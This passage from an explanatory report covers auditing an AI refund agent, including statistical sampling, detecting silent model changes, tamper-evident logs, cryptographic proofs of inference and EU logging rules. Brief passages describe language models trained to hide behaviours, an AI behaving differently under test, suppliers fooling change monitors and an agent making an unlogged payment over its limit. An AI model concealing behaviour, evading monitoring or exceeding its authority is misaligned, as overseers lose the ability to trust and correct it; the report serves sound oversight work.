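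Replaying old cases on the *old* version is also difficult. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for AI agents, points out that models hosted by a supplier change over time, so running the same prompt a month later may not reproduce the original result. The recorder therefore distinguishes between inspecting a stored run, without running anything again, and re-running the agent with stored results in place of live ones. An auditor who wants to know why the agent refused a refund in March should inspect the stored run, because a new run may give a different answer for different reasons.

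Old requests also don't reflect customers' new habits. One remedy is a "shadow deployment", which *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) lists among the standard ways to release a model gradually. The new version handles current requests in the background, while only the old version's decisions take effect, so the new version's mistakes don't affect customers. But customers see only the old version's replies, so the shop doesn't learn how they would respond to the new one.

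### Documents and interviews

Tests measure what the agent does, but they are less good at explaining why, and they can't establish what the shop would do if something went wrong. If sampling shows that the agent refuses too many late requests from one district, the auditor might read the agent's instructions and find a line telling it to refuse any claim where the courier's scan is missing. That would explain the excess refusals and suggest a fix. Vadlamani and colleagues stress that failures often come from the surrounding system, such as the data pipeline or the way its parts fit together, and an engineer may know about such a weakness long before it appears in a sample.

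Interviews can also reveal gaps in the data. If the agent discourages a customer who then closes the chat, the database may not record a refusal. An auditor who randomly samples recorded decisions would miss these customers unless an engineer mentioned how the database counts refusals.

Staff tend to describe what is supposed to happen. A manager may believe that customers reach an employee within ten minutes, but the auditor should still ask for an employee at random times of day and measure the wait. The auditor could also ask how many of the AI agent's refusals employees reversed last month. If they reversed none out of 300, either the refusals were sound or the employees don't really have the authority to change them. Reading 30 of the files would help to tell which.

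Auditors who rely on documents and interviews, as in the AstraZeneca audit, cannot establish how often a system errs. Public documents are even weaker evidence. Brundage and colleagues note that such documents rarely show whether a company softened or withheld unfavourable results, which is one reason they want auditors to see non-public records and speak to staff.

### What each kind of access allows

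| Access | What the auditor can do | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Outside only | Submit requests and read the replies | Real approval rates, other customers' cases, past decisions |
| Internal records | Sample real decisions, compare groups, replay old requests with the shop's help | Anything the shop did not record |
| The model itself | Run any number of tests on a fixed copy, read the model's confidence, study its internal workings | How the shop's staff and other software use the model's output |

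Outside access is the most restrictive kind for testing a refund agent because each test request needs a real order. An outsider would have to buy and return goods, so testing 500 pairs would be expensive. Contracts can also limit testing. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models and found that six have terms that either restrict benchmarking or forbid competitive uses, which might include benchmarking. They propose legal protection for good-faith testing.

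Outsiders can sometimes substitute public data for private records. Williams and colleagues repeated their replay with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Their predicted rates of misbehaviour were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Public data is still useful for auditing a general chatbot, but there is unlikely to be a public collection of a particular shop's refund requests.

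Experimental results are mixed on whether an auditor learns more by seeing inside the model. Pitsiorlas and colleagues compared auditors who see only the model's decisions with auditors who also see its probabilities or its logits, the raw scores from which it calculates the probabilities. In one of the cases with a gap of about 9 points, the auditor needed an average of 2,349 queries with decisions alone, 2,157 with probabilities and 708 with logits. But logits did not help with the second fairness measure, and in two cases they left the audit inconclusive where decisions alone had been enough. Average logits are also only a proxy for the decisions that affect people.

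Access to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, made little difference to audits in a study of medical prediction models. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models on data from stroke patients and planted one flaw, such as a lowered risk prediction for a particular subgroup, in each of 24 copies. They then had the language model GPT-6 Astra audit every model three times by sending queries and reading the predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 runs on altered copies. When they also gave it the weights of two unaltered models, it described those models about as accurately as it had from queries alone.

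However, the AI auditor also alleged many other problems. The researchers could check 1,089 of these claims, and 60% failed. Most of the failed claims described something present in the model but too small to pass the researchers' threshold, while 15% of the 1,089 described something the researchers could not find at all. A simple program written for the purpose found all 24 flaws, although its developers knew which kinds of flaw to look for. A shop could reasonably use an AI auditor to suggest where to look, but someone would need to confirm each suggestion on real cases.

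Language models are harder to audit than small prediction models, and they may conceal things. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users, and not to admit it. An AI investigator with up to ten guesses identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs just by chatting with the model. The best external tool, in which a second model writes many varied texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58%. Tools that read or alter the model's internal activity helped with some of the easier models, but none matched the best external tools, and one internal tool lowered the success rate to 22%. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one might make better use of the target's internal activity.

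Internal records are probably more useful than the model's weights for auditing the refund agent, because they contain the real requests and decisions. The shop also couldn't hand over the weights, since it rents the model. Deeper access matters more when the auditor cannot take the company's word. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of assurance levels and consider the top two unachievable with present methods. On that scale, auditors can rule out significant deception by the company being audited only at the highest level.

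### Testing the same system every month

If the shop repeats a test every month instead of running it once, false alarms accumulate. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of raising an alarm when nothing is wrong. Over twelve independent monthly tests, the chance of no false alarm is 0.95 to the power of 12, or 54%, so an acceptable agent has a 46% chance of triggering at least one alarm within the year. Checking the results after every case and stopping at the first bad result raises the chance of a false alarm even further.

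The simplest correction is to make each test stricter. With twelve tests, the shop could run each at the 0.42% level, a twelfth of 5%, but it would need to know the number of tests in advance. To keep testing indefinitely, it can start at 2.5% and halve the level for each new test. By the twelfth test, however, the level is about 0.001%, and the agent would have to perform very badly to trigger an alarm.

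Chugg and colleagues recommend a different approach, in which the auditor in effect bets against the system. A version for the shop's 2% error limit works like this:

1. Start a score at 1.
2. Draw a random decision and have someone judge it.
3. If the decision is wrong, multiply the score by 2. If it is right, multiply the score by 0.96/0.98, or about 0.98.
4. Raise an alarm if the score reaches 20. Otherwise go back to step 2, for as long as the agent is in use.

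The multipliers compare an error rate of 4% with the permitted 2%. A wrong decision is twice as likely at 4%, so it doubles the score, while a right one is 0.96/0.98 times as likely, so it lowers the score by about 2%. For example, 30 right decisions in a row take the score from 1 to 0.54. A wrong one then raises it to 1.08, ten more right ones lower it to 0.88, and another wrong one raises it to 1.75. It takes about 34 right decisions to cancel a wrong one.

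The threshold of 20 limits the chance of a false alarm to at most 5%. If the true error rate is exactly 2%, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (0.96/0.98), which equals 1, so the expected score stays the same. If 1,000 shops had agents with this error rate, and each shop started with a score of 1 and stopped if it reached 20, their expected total would stay at 1,000. Each shop that reached 20 would contribute at least 20 to that total, so on average no more than 50 shops, or 5%, could ever reach it. This is a case of Ville's inequality, and it holds however often the auditor checks the score and however long the test runs. If the error rate is below 2%, the score tends to shrink and false alarms are even rarer.

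If the true error rate is 4%, the logarithm of the score rises by an average of 0.04 × ln 2 + 0.96 × ln(0.96/0.98), or about 0.0079, per case. Reaching 20 requires a rise of ln 20, or about 3.0, so the alarm takes roughly 380 cases on average. The true average is somewhat higher because the last doubling usually overshoots 20. Individual runs vary a lot. Five wrong decisions among the first 25 would be enough for an alarm, while an unlucky auditor might wait for more than 1,000 cases.

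This simple version has two weaknesses. First, it is designed to detect an error rate of about 4%. The score tends to rise only when the error rate is above about 2.9%, so at 2.5%, which is also over the limit, the alarm may never come. Second, a good record delays the alarm. After 1,000 cases with an error rate of 1%, the score would typically be around one millionth. If the error rate then rose to 4%, the alarm would take about 2,100 cases instead of 380. The shop can restart the score at 1 whenever it learns of a new model version, but each restart brings a new 5% chance of a false alarm.

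Chugg and colleagues deal with the first weakness by adjusting the size of the bet to the cases seen so far, without looking at the next one. Their auditor tests for fairness between groups by drawing one decision from each group at a time and betting that one group will do better. With a fixed bet of one-sixth, for instance, the score rises by a sixth when the agent approves the customer from the first district and refuses the one from the second, falls by a sixth in the opposite case, and otherwise stays the same. At approval rates of 20% and 15%, the score would take about 700 pairs to reach an alarm level of 20, and the alarm would show only that the rates differ.

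If the shop tolerates a small gap, the auditor splits the starting stake between two games, one for each direction, and raises an alarm when either score reaches 40 times its starting value. The expected number of cases needed to detect a gap is roughly proportional to the inverse square of how far the true gap exceeds the tolerance, so a gap half as far over the limit takes about four times as many cases. No statistical method can remove this difficulty entirely. Pitsiorlas and colleagues met the same problem with a different stopping rule, whose error rates they do not guarantee.

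Chugg and colleagues tested their betting method on credit default, US census and health insurance data. They compared it with an ordinary test repeated on successive batches of cases. Without correction, the repeated test raised far more false alarms than its nominal level allowed, and the halving correction made it slow. The betting method stayed within its nominal false alarm rate and was almost always the fastest at any given rate. It also detected the change when the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps.

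### Detecting a change of model

An auditor also needs to know whether the agent running in May is the same one that passed in March, but suppliers often don't provide a way to tell. Besides the nine model companies, Abraham and Bucknall examined seven hosts, companies that run other developers' models for customers. All nine model companies offered names for specific versions, but only two published a central list matching their general model names to those versions. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering a request was the one described in its safety documents. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases over 19 months. One researcher did the scoring, although the other checked the evidence for it.

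Researchers have therefore looked for ways to detect changes from the outside. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method based on the probabilities that a language model assigns to every possible next token, meaning a word or piece of a word. Some services return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the reply. Almost any change to a model shifts these numbers slightly, so the researchers could send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply and watch for a sudden change in the numbers. In laboratory tests, this method could detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks cost an estimated 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices.

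Researchers monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses where software sends its requests, at ten providers for more than four months. Measurements fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared each run of 24 hourly samples with the next and flagged only differences that were large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year of observation. None occurred on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, and 34 of the 37 involved models whose weights are public. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. The changes are therefore unconfirmed, but the cautious threshold makes it unlikely that most were noise.

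Only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned these probabilities. A later method, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), needs only the reply itself. It searches for short prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's most likely output. With the randomness setting at its minimum, the model sometimes returns one and sometimes the other, and even a tiny change to the model can break the tie. The auditor samples each prompt 50 times at the start and a few times at each later check, and looks for a change in the mix of replies.

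Over 23 days, the researchers checked 53 endpoints once a day and found eight lasting changes. The public changelog of one host, Together AI, confirmed one of them. On 29 January, the host had redirected requests for a model from the company Mistral to a different model with twice as many parameters. A customer who didn't read the changelog would have kept using the old name and received answers from the other model. Hourly monitoring would have cost an average of 52 cents per endpoint per year. The rate of changes was higher than in the earlier study, but the endpoints and criteria were different, so changes have not necessarily become more common.

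Even an honest supplier might not announce a change to its system, because some changes are accidental and it may not know about them. Chauvin and colleagues cite faults in Anthropic's infrastructure that degraded Claude's answers for weeks in 2025 before anyone detected them. At their peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to one model.

These methods detect that something changed, but not what changed or whether it matters. A new graphics processor can trigger an alarm, and so can a new model that refuses twice as many refunds. After an alarm, the shop has reason to rerun its stored requests and restart its error score. A supplier could also evade detection by recognising the monitoring prompts and answering them from a stored copy, though it would risk its reputation if this were discovered.

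Testing would be simpler if suppliers identified their models verifiably. Abraham and Bucknall found one host, Replicate, that labels every version with a code calculated from its contents, so an auditor who notes the code in March can confirm in May that the model is identical. The code would not cover the shop's own instructions to the agent or its payments tool, so the shop would have to track those versions itself.

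## Recording the evidence

An auditor can only sample or replay decisions that the shop stored properly. If the database records only "request 5107: refused", nobody can tell two months later whether the refusal was right. An audit trail is an ordered record that lets someone else reconstruct what the system did and what the auditor checked. The shop's software records the agent's actions as it works, and the auditor adds a record of the checks.

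### What to record about one decision

Suppose a customer reports that a $45 vase arrived broken, and the agent refuses a refund. A later auditor would need the following:

| Item | Record for request 5107 |
|---|---|
| Time | Request received on 14 March at 10:02:11, decision sent at 10:02:19 |
| Input | The customer's message and photograph |
| Model version | The supplier's most specific version name, and the randomness setting |
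| Prompt version | Version 12 of the shop's instructions to the agent |
| Documents retrieved | The order, the tracking record and the returns policy, as they read at that moment |
| Output | The refusal, in the words the customer saw |
| Actions taken | Two lookups and no payment |
| Human override | An employee reversed the refusal on 16 March and paid $45, because the photograph showed the damage |

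The shop should store copies of the retrieved documents rather than links to them, because the courier's records change and a replay has to use the versions that were originally retrieved.

The software should open a log entry as soon as a request arrives, because waiting for a decision would leave out customers who gave up halfway. A draft international standard on AI system logging, listed by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC as *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), has separate triggers for a user's request and its outcome, so an abandoned chat would appear as a request with no outcome. According to the draft's introduction, developers often can't know what is important to log until the system is running. The shop might learn only from complaints, for example, that it should have been storing the time of the courier's last scan. Recording everything has drawbacks too, since the draft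 warns that logging adds cost and can slow a system down.

Records of human review often lack detail. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, criticises companies for using an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. It instead recommends documenting a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, the event that triggers a review, the route for escalating a case, and what happened when the system misbehaved. The shop should also log reviews that left the agent's decision in place. Otherwise, an auditor who finds no reversals can't tell whether employees agreed with the agent or never checked its decisions.

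### What the auditor records about the audit

An auditor who reports that 14 of 400 refusals were wrongful should keep enough records for a second auditor to check the figure. The second auditor needs the exact wording of the criterion, the version of the returns policy that applied, and the full list of refusals from which the first auditor drew the 400. If the first auditor chose cases with a random number generator, the records should include its seed, the starting number that determines the whole sequence. Anyone with the list, the seed and the same software can draw the same 400 cases.

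For each case, the auditor notes who judged it, what they decided and why. The auditor should also record disagreements, because if two employees disagreed about 20 of the refusals, the figure of 14 is much less certain than it looks.

The file should also include abandoned tests, repeated tests and excluded cases, with reasons. Otherwise, an auditor could draw three samples, report only the most flattering one and still produce a flawless file for that sample. The file should list any records the shop declined to provide and any changes to the agent during the audit.

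Finally, each finding needs a link to the log entries that support it. Lupo and colleagues, whose framework depends on such links, observe that organisations rarely connect their logs systematically to their governance claims. The shop, for example, might claim that employees can reverse refusals. The control would be a button in their software, and the evidence would be the logged reversal of request 5107.

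### How a tamper-evident log works

The shop owns the log and might want to change it to make itself look better before the auditor arrives. A tamper-evident log makes later changes visible, though it doesn't prevent them. It relies on cryptographic hash functions. A common one, SHA-256, turns a text of any length into a code of 64 characters. The same text always gives the same code, a change of one letter gives a completely different one, and it should be infeasible to find a second text with the same code.

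*aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for controlling what AI agents may do, builds its log roughly like this:

1. The software writes an entry with a sequence number and the details of the event.
2. It adds the fingerprint of the previous entry. The first entry uses a fixed starting value.
3. It calculates a fingerprint of all this and stores it with the entry.
4. The operator can copy the latest fingerprint to a place outside its own control.

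Here are three entries, with invented fingerprints of four characters instead of 64. The last column shows what the fingerprints would become if someone changed "refused" to "paid" in entry 1 and recalculated everything after it.

| Entry | Event | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint | After a full rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Request 5107, broken vase: refused | 0000 | 7a3e | e88b |
| 2 | Request 5108, coat too small: paid | 7a3e | c419 | 19f5 |
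| 3 | Request 5109, late return: refused | c419 | 52d0 | 0b6c |

Suppose an employee changes only the word in entry 1. The auditor recalculates the fingerprint, gets e88b and sees that the entry still carries 7a3e. If the employee also replaces 7a3e with e88b in entry 1, that entry passes this check, but entry 2 still lists 7a3e as entry 1's fingerprint. Correcting entry 2 changes its own fingerprint, which then no longer matches the one recorded in entry 3.

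A determined employee can rewrite the rest of the log so that all three entries agree with each other and nothing inside it reveals the change. The shop therefore needs to deposit a fingerprint with an outsider. If it deposited 52d0 on the day, the auditor can compare that with the 0b6c at the end of the rewritten log and see that someone altered it. The deposit also exposes a simpler trick, deleting entry 3, which would leave the first two entries as a valid chain.

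Entries written since the last deposit have no such protection. At 10,000 requests a month, the agent decides about 14 an hour, so an hourly deposit would leave roughly 14 decisions open to undetected rewriting at any time.

The outsider could be the auditor, who would only have to keep a list of codes. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) discusses more formal arrangements, including timestamping services, blockchains, and public transparency logs like those that record websites' security certificates. It points out that if the operator also runs the second log, the auditor still has to trust the operator.

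*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) uses a refinement called a Merkle tree. The software combines fingerprints in pairs, takes the fingerprint of each pair, repeats this until one is left, and deposits that one. With 1,024 entries this takes ten rounds. The shop can then prove that an entry was among them by showing that entry and ten other fingerprints, while the remaining 1,023 entries stay private. A customer disputing a refusal could check the record of their own case this way.

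Auditors can apply the same technique to their own work by depositing a fingerprint of the criteria and the sampling plan before the first test. Anyone can later check that the 2% limit was not raised from 1% after testing began.

### What the log leaves open

The chain shows that nobody altered the entries after the deposit, but not that they were true when the software wrote them. If a bug records every refusal as "customer withdrew the request", the log will preserve the mistake. If the agent logs a reason for refusing, the chain shows that the agent gave this reason at the time, but something else may have caused the refusal.

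The log may also be incomplete, and *Agent Flight Recorder* excludes completeness from its goals. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) presents this problem as a short proof. Two shops might each forbid their agent to pay more than $200 without approval. One agent always obeys, while the other once paid $500 and the software never logged the payment. The shops hand over identical logs, which pass every check. Since the auditor can't tell the two shops apart, signing and chaining the logs can't establish that the agent kept to its limit.

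An experiment cited in the same paper supports this. The experimenters introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into an AI agent's records. A hash chain over the log kept by the software running the agent flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

An auditor can prove a violation from a log more easily than rule one out. One authentic entry showing a $500 payment refutes the claim that the agent stayed within its limit, provided the auditor also has a complete record of the permissions people gave it. To support the claim, the auditor needs independent records in which any violation would appear. The shop's bank has such records for payments. If the bank counts 2,031 refunds in March and the log has 2,028, three are missing from the log. The bank has no record of refusals, but the company hosting the chat window may know how many conversations customers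 opened.

The shop can also make it harder for the agent to act without being logged. *aiAuthZ* puts authorisation on a separate machine from the agent and logs every decision about whether the agent may use a tool. If the agent needs authorisation from that machine before paying, it shouldn't be able to pay without leaving an entry. This doesn't cover what the agent tells customers, because it needs no permission to talk.

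### Proving which model ran

The log entry for request 5107 lists a model version, but the shop copied that name from its supplier. The supplier won't hand over the model's weights for checking, because they are its main trade secret. In principle, two techniques can let an auditor confirm which model produced a reply without seeing the weights.

One method relies on secure hardware. Part of the chip, often called a secure enclave, takes a fingerprint of the software and model loaded into it and signs the result with a key built into the chip. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprint with the one from the March audit. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, urged industry and academia to develop such features for AI chips. The chip runs the model in the ordinary way, so the supplier avoids the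 heavy calculations of a mathematical proof, but the auditor has to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has extracted the key.

The other technique is a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of data that lets someone check that a calculation was correct without seeing the secret numbers in it. The supplier first publishes a commitment, which works like a fingerprint of the weights. It can then send each reply with a proof that running the committed weights on the request gives that reply. The auditor checks the proof and compares the commitment with the one for the announced model. In *NanoZK* (2026), the supplier proves each layer of the model separately and links the layers with hashes, so many machines can work on the proof at once. For the small models the paper measured, the proofs take up about 6.9 kilobytes per layer.

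The obstacle is the time it takes to produce a proof. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 44 minutes for every token from LLaMA-2-7B. It also cites an estimate that another system, zkLLM, running on a model nearly twice as large, would take about 23 days to commit to a 2,000-token reply and 18 days to prove it.

More recent measurements are much lower. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed zkLLM at 388 seconds for a complete run of LLaMA-2-7B, plus about two seconds to check the proof. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reported 33.6 seconds to prove a run over 1,024 tokens on a model of the same size, which is still 341 times as long as running the model without a proof. The 33.6-second figure comes from a single trial and excludes one-off preparation, so part of the apparent improvement since the earlier measurement may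 come from differences in what each team counted.

Proving time and memory use also vary greatly between proof systems. In the same tests, a system called DeepProve took 1,278 seconds for 1,024 tokens on a model with only 270 million parameters, and used 260 gigabytes of main memory. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) ran DeepProve without graphics processors on GPT-2, a family of models from 2019. Proving a run over just 16 tokens took 104 seconds for the smallest version tested and 526 seconds for the largest.

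If each request needed only one run of that size, proofs for all 10,000 of the shop's monthly requests would take about 93 hours of machine time, at 33.6 seconds each. A random sample of 300 would take under three hours. The supplier would have to commit to the model behind every reply before learning which replies the auditor had picked. Otherwise, it could use the right model only for those. A commercial refund agent probably runs on a far larger model and calls it several times per request, so the proofs would take longer.

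Methods that need less computation provide less certainty. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a protocol in which the supplier commits to all the intermediate values of a run, then reveals only those along a few paths through the network. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds and checking takes about 12. However, the proof is 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM, and it reveals the weights along the chosen paths. The protocol's security also depends on an assumption, roughly that different models produce distinguishable intermediate values, which the paper supports with experiments. zkLLM relies on standard cryptography instead.

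These methods would catch a supplier that quietly switched models in May, so an auditor could trust the version name in the log. None of them tests whether the model's answer was right.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has explicit logging rules only for systems it classes as high-risk, and these rules start to apply in December 2027 at the earliest, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. Many high-risk systems are used in the sensitive areas listed in the Act's Annex III. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, includes employment, education, and essential private and public services among these areas. Refunds for vases and coats almost certainly fall outside them, so the shop's logging would be voluntary under this law. A similar agent deciding claims for welfare benefits would probably be covered.

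The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider and the deployer (the organisation using the system). The article specifies what the logs must contain only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces. Those systems must record at least when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result.

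Article 19, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, obliges providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months. Paragraph 6 of the European Commission's *Article 26* gives deployers the same duty. Both articles allow exceptions under other laws, especially data protection law. The phrase "under their control" could leave gaps, because a company that rents an agent may never receive the supplier's logs unless its contract provides for them.

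Six months is short compared with the audit cycles in use. If a company keeps its logs only for the six-month minimum, an auditor who visits every March can examine decisions back to the previous September, but the logs from April to August are gone. A company that expects annual audits therefore has to keep its logs for longer, or have someone review a sample before deleting them.

Standards bodies are filling in the details that Article 12 leaves out. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached the final-draft stage and that a European companion, prEN 18229-1, had gone out for comment. The companion draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), depends on the international standard for some of its requirements and adds an annex that maps them to the AI Act. It has provisions for events that may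 indicate a substantial modification, and for continually reassessing which events to log. If the EU formally adopts it as a harmonised standard, companies that follow it will be presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that lets AI standards skip the formal vote if the comment stage ends in approval. The drafters would then address the comments in the next version, so companies may have to build their logging around a first edition with known shortcomings.

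### Keeping records and protecting customers

An auditor would like the shop to keep its refund log complete and unaltered, but a useful log contains customers' personal data. It includes their addresses and purchases, photographs of their living rooms, and sometimes an explanation that a return was late because the customer was in hospital. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires, and it lets people have their data erased in some circumstances.

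*aiAuthZ* makes it possible to erase a customer's message without breaking the hash chain. Deleting the whole entry would break it, so the software clears only the message when the retention period ends, and adds an entry recording that it did. The chain still verifies because each entry's fingerprint is calculated from the decision and a fingerprint of the message, not from the encrypted message itself. The log still shows that the agent refused request 5107 on 14 March.

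Someone with the log can sometimes work out a deleted message from its remaining fingerprint. If the message was only a six-digit order number, they could calculate the fingerprints of all one million possibilities and find the match in seconds. The usual remedy is to combine the message with a long random number before taking the fingerprint, and to delete that number along with the message.

Records deposited with outside parties need similar care, because the operator may be unable to withdraw them. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* recommends giving outsiders only fingerprints and keeping sensitive records in-house. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts every entry's contents by default, so the operator can disclose single events to an auditor without revealing the rest.

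Shops can also replace names and addresses with codes and store the key separately. This protects customers if the log leaks, but an auditor comparing approval rates between districts still has to know which district each customer lives in. For that test, the shop could keep only the district from each address. A later auditor who suspects that the agent treats customers differently because of their names would need the names as well.

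Once the messages are erased, an auditor can still count refusals but cannot judge whether they were correct. The shop could therefore have employees judge a random sample of cases each month, while the messages still exist, and keep their judgements permanently. It might also keep the full records for a small part of the sample until the next audit, with names removed and access limited to the auditor. Nobody can reopen the other cases, so if the auditor discovers in December that the agent had been misreading photographs since March, the shop may no longer be able to tell which customers it owes money.

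## Judging whether the evidence supports a conclusion

After the tests, the auditor of the refund agent has a sample of decisions, a log, some documents and interview notes. Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks, and some may conflict. The auditor has to decide what conclusion, if any, the evidence supports. Financial auditors have detailed rules for deciding this, and AI auditors have started to borrow them.

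### Enough evidence of the right kind

The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the evidence standard of the US body that oversees auditors of public companies, requires evidence to be both sufficient and appropriate. Sufficiency is the quantity of evidence, and appropriateness is its quality, meaning its relevance and reliability. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), a national edition of the international standard for assurance on anything other than past financial statements, sets the same two tests. It requires more evidence when the risk of a serious error is higher and less when the evidence is better, but collecting more evidence doesn't make up for poor quality. For example, ten thousand customer ratings of the agent's politeness would not show whether its refusals were right.

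When a claim is about a rate, a calculation can show whether the evidence is sufficient. Srivastava treats such a claim as supported only if the upper end of the confidence interval is at or below the limit. In the invented example with the 10% limit on forced refunds, all 25 attempts fail, but the true rate could still be as high as 13.7%, so the claim stays unresolved. The operator then adds a separate check on payments, and another 60 attempts all fail. This lowers the upper end to 6.0%, which is enough to support the claim.

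Whether evidence is relevant depends on what the auditor wants to conclude. A sample of refused refunds can reveal refunds that were wrongly refused but not ones that were wrongly granted, and a national approval rate can't show how the agent treats one district. How the auditor picked the cases also matters. The PCAOB doesn't let auditors project results from hand-picked items onto everything else. If an auditor picks 50 refusals because they look suspicious and finds 20 errors, the auditor can't conclude that 40% of all refusals are wrong.

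### Ranking evidence by reliability

Auditors following either standard start from a few generalisations. Evidence from outside the company is usually more reliable than evidence from inside, and what the auditor checks directly is more reliable than what someone reports. ISAE 3000 also ranks written records above spoken statements. For the refund agent, this suggests roughly the following order, from weakest to strongest:

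1. A manager tells the auditor that the agent rarely makes mistakes.
2. An internal report from April gives the agent's error rate.
3. The shop's log shows the decisions, and the auditor has tested the controls that keep it complete and accurate.
4. The shop's bank sends the auditor its own list of refunds.
5. The auditor draws a random sample of decisions and checks them against the policy.

Under the PCAOB's standard, interviews with a company's staff are never enough by themselves to show that a control works.

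The order has exceptions. An outside source may know too little. The bank knows how much the shop paid, but not whether the customer was entitled to the money. The company may also handle outside evidence before the auditor sees it. If the shop forwards the courier's tracking data as a spreadsheet, the PCAOB's rules require the auditor to find out how the shop received and stored it. The auditor then tests either the data, to see whether anyone changed it, or the shop's controls over it.

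Direct checks can mislead as well. The PCAOB warns that people may do a job differently while an auditor watches. For example, staff might answer customers within ten minutes during a visit but take an hour the next day. An AI system may also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use.

Srivastava ranks the people who produce the evidence from least to most independent: the team that built the system, a separate team under the same management, an independent function inside the organisation, and an outsider with no commercial stake. But independence doesn't make a result correct, because a careless outsider can produce worse evidence than a careful engineer.

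Auditors can be more confident in a conclusion when different kinds of evidence support it. Suppose a manager reports that customers reach an employee within ten minutes and the logged average is eight, but the auditor's own test calls take 40. The auditor has to explain the difference before relying on any of these figures. A refusal can also be evidence, for example if the manager won't confirm the ten-minute figure in writing.

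### Correcting for an AI grader's errors

The shop could have a language model read a whole month's conversations and flag those with a particular fault, such as a wrong delivery date. The auditor can measure how reliable the model is by having people check some of the same conversations.

Suppose the grader flags 500 of 10,000 conversations, or 5%. The checks show that it catches 80% of real faults (its sensitivity) and clears 97% of sound conversations (its specificity). If 260 conversations contain the fault, the grader catches 208 of them and wrongly flags 3% of the other 9,740, or 292. Together these account for the 500 flags, so the true fault rate is about 2.6%, roughly half the flagged share, and most of the flags are false alarms.

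*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the general formula from the same reasoning. Let p be the flagged share, θ the true fault rate, q₁ the sensitivity and q₀ the specificity. The flagged share consists of correct flags and false alarms:

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1) = (0.05 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.97 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.77 ≈ 0.026

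An auditor who only needs to know whether the fault rate is below a limit can adjust the limit instead, as *Noisy but Valid* (2026) proposes. With this grader, a true fault rate of 2% corresponds to a flagged share of about 4.5% (0.03 + 0.77 × 0.02). A flagged share of 5% is above that adjusted limit, so it is no evidence that the system meets the 2% limit.

The auditor knows the grader's accuracy only from a sample, and small errors in its specificity, the share of sound conversations it clears, matter a great deal because nearly all conversations are sound. The fault rate is 1.3% if the specificity is 96%, but 3.8% if it is 98%. Sensitivity matters much less here, since lowering it from 80% to 70% raises the estimate only to 3.0%.

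Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. Apart from some adjustments for small samples, it extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, and the standard error is:

√[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here n is the number of conversations the grader read, and people checked its verdicts on m₀ sound conversations and m₁ faulty ones. If m₀ is 200 and m₁ is 100, the interval runs from 0 to 5.3%. Having the grader read a million conversations instead of 10,000 would hardly narrow it, but checking 2,000 sound conversations instead of 200 would narrow it to between 1.5% and 3.7%.

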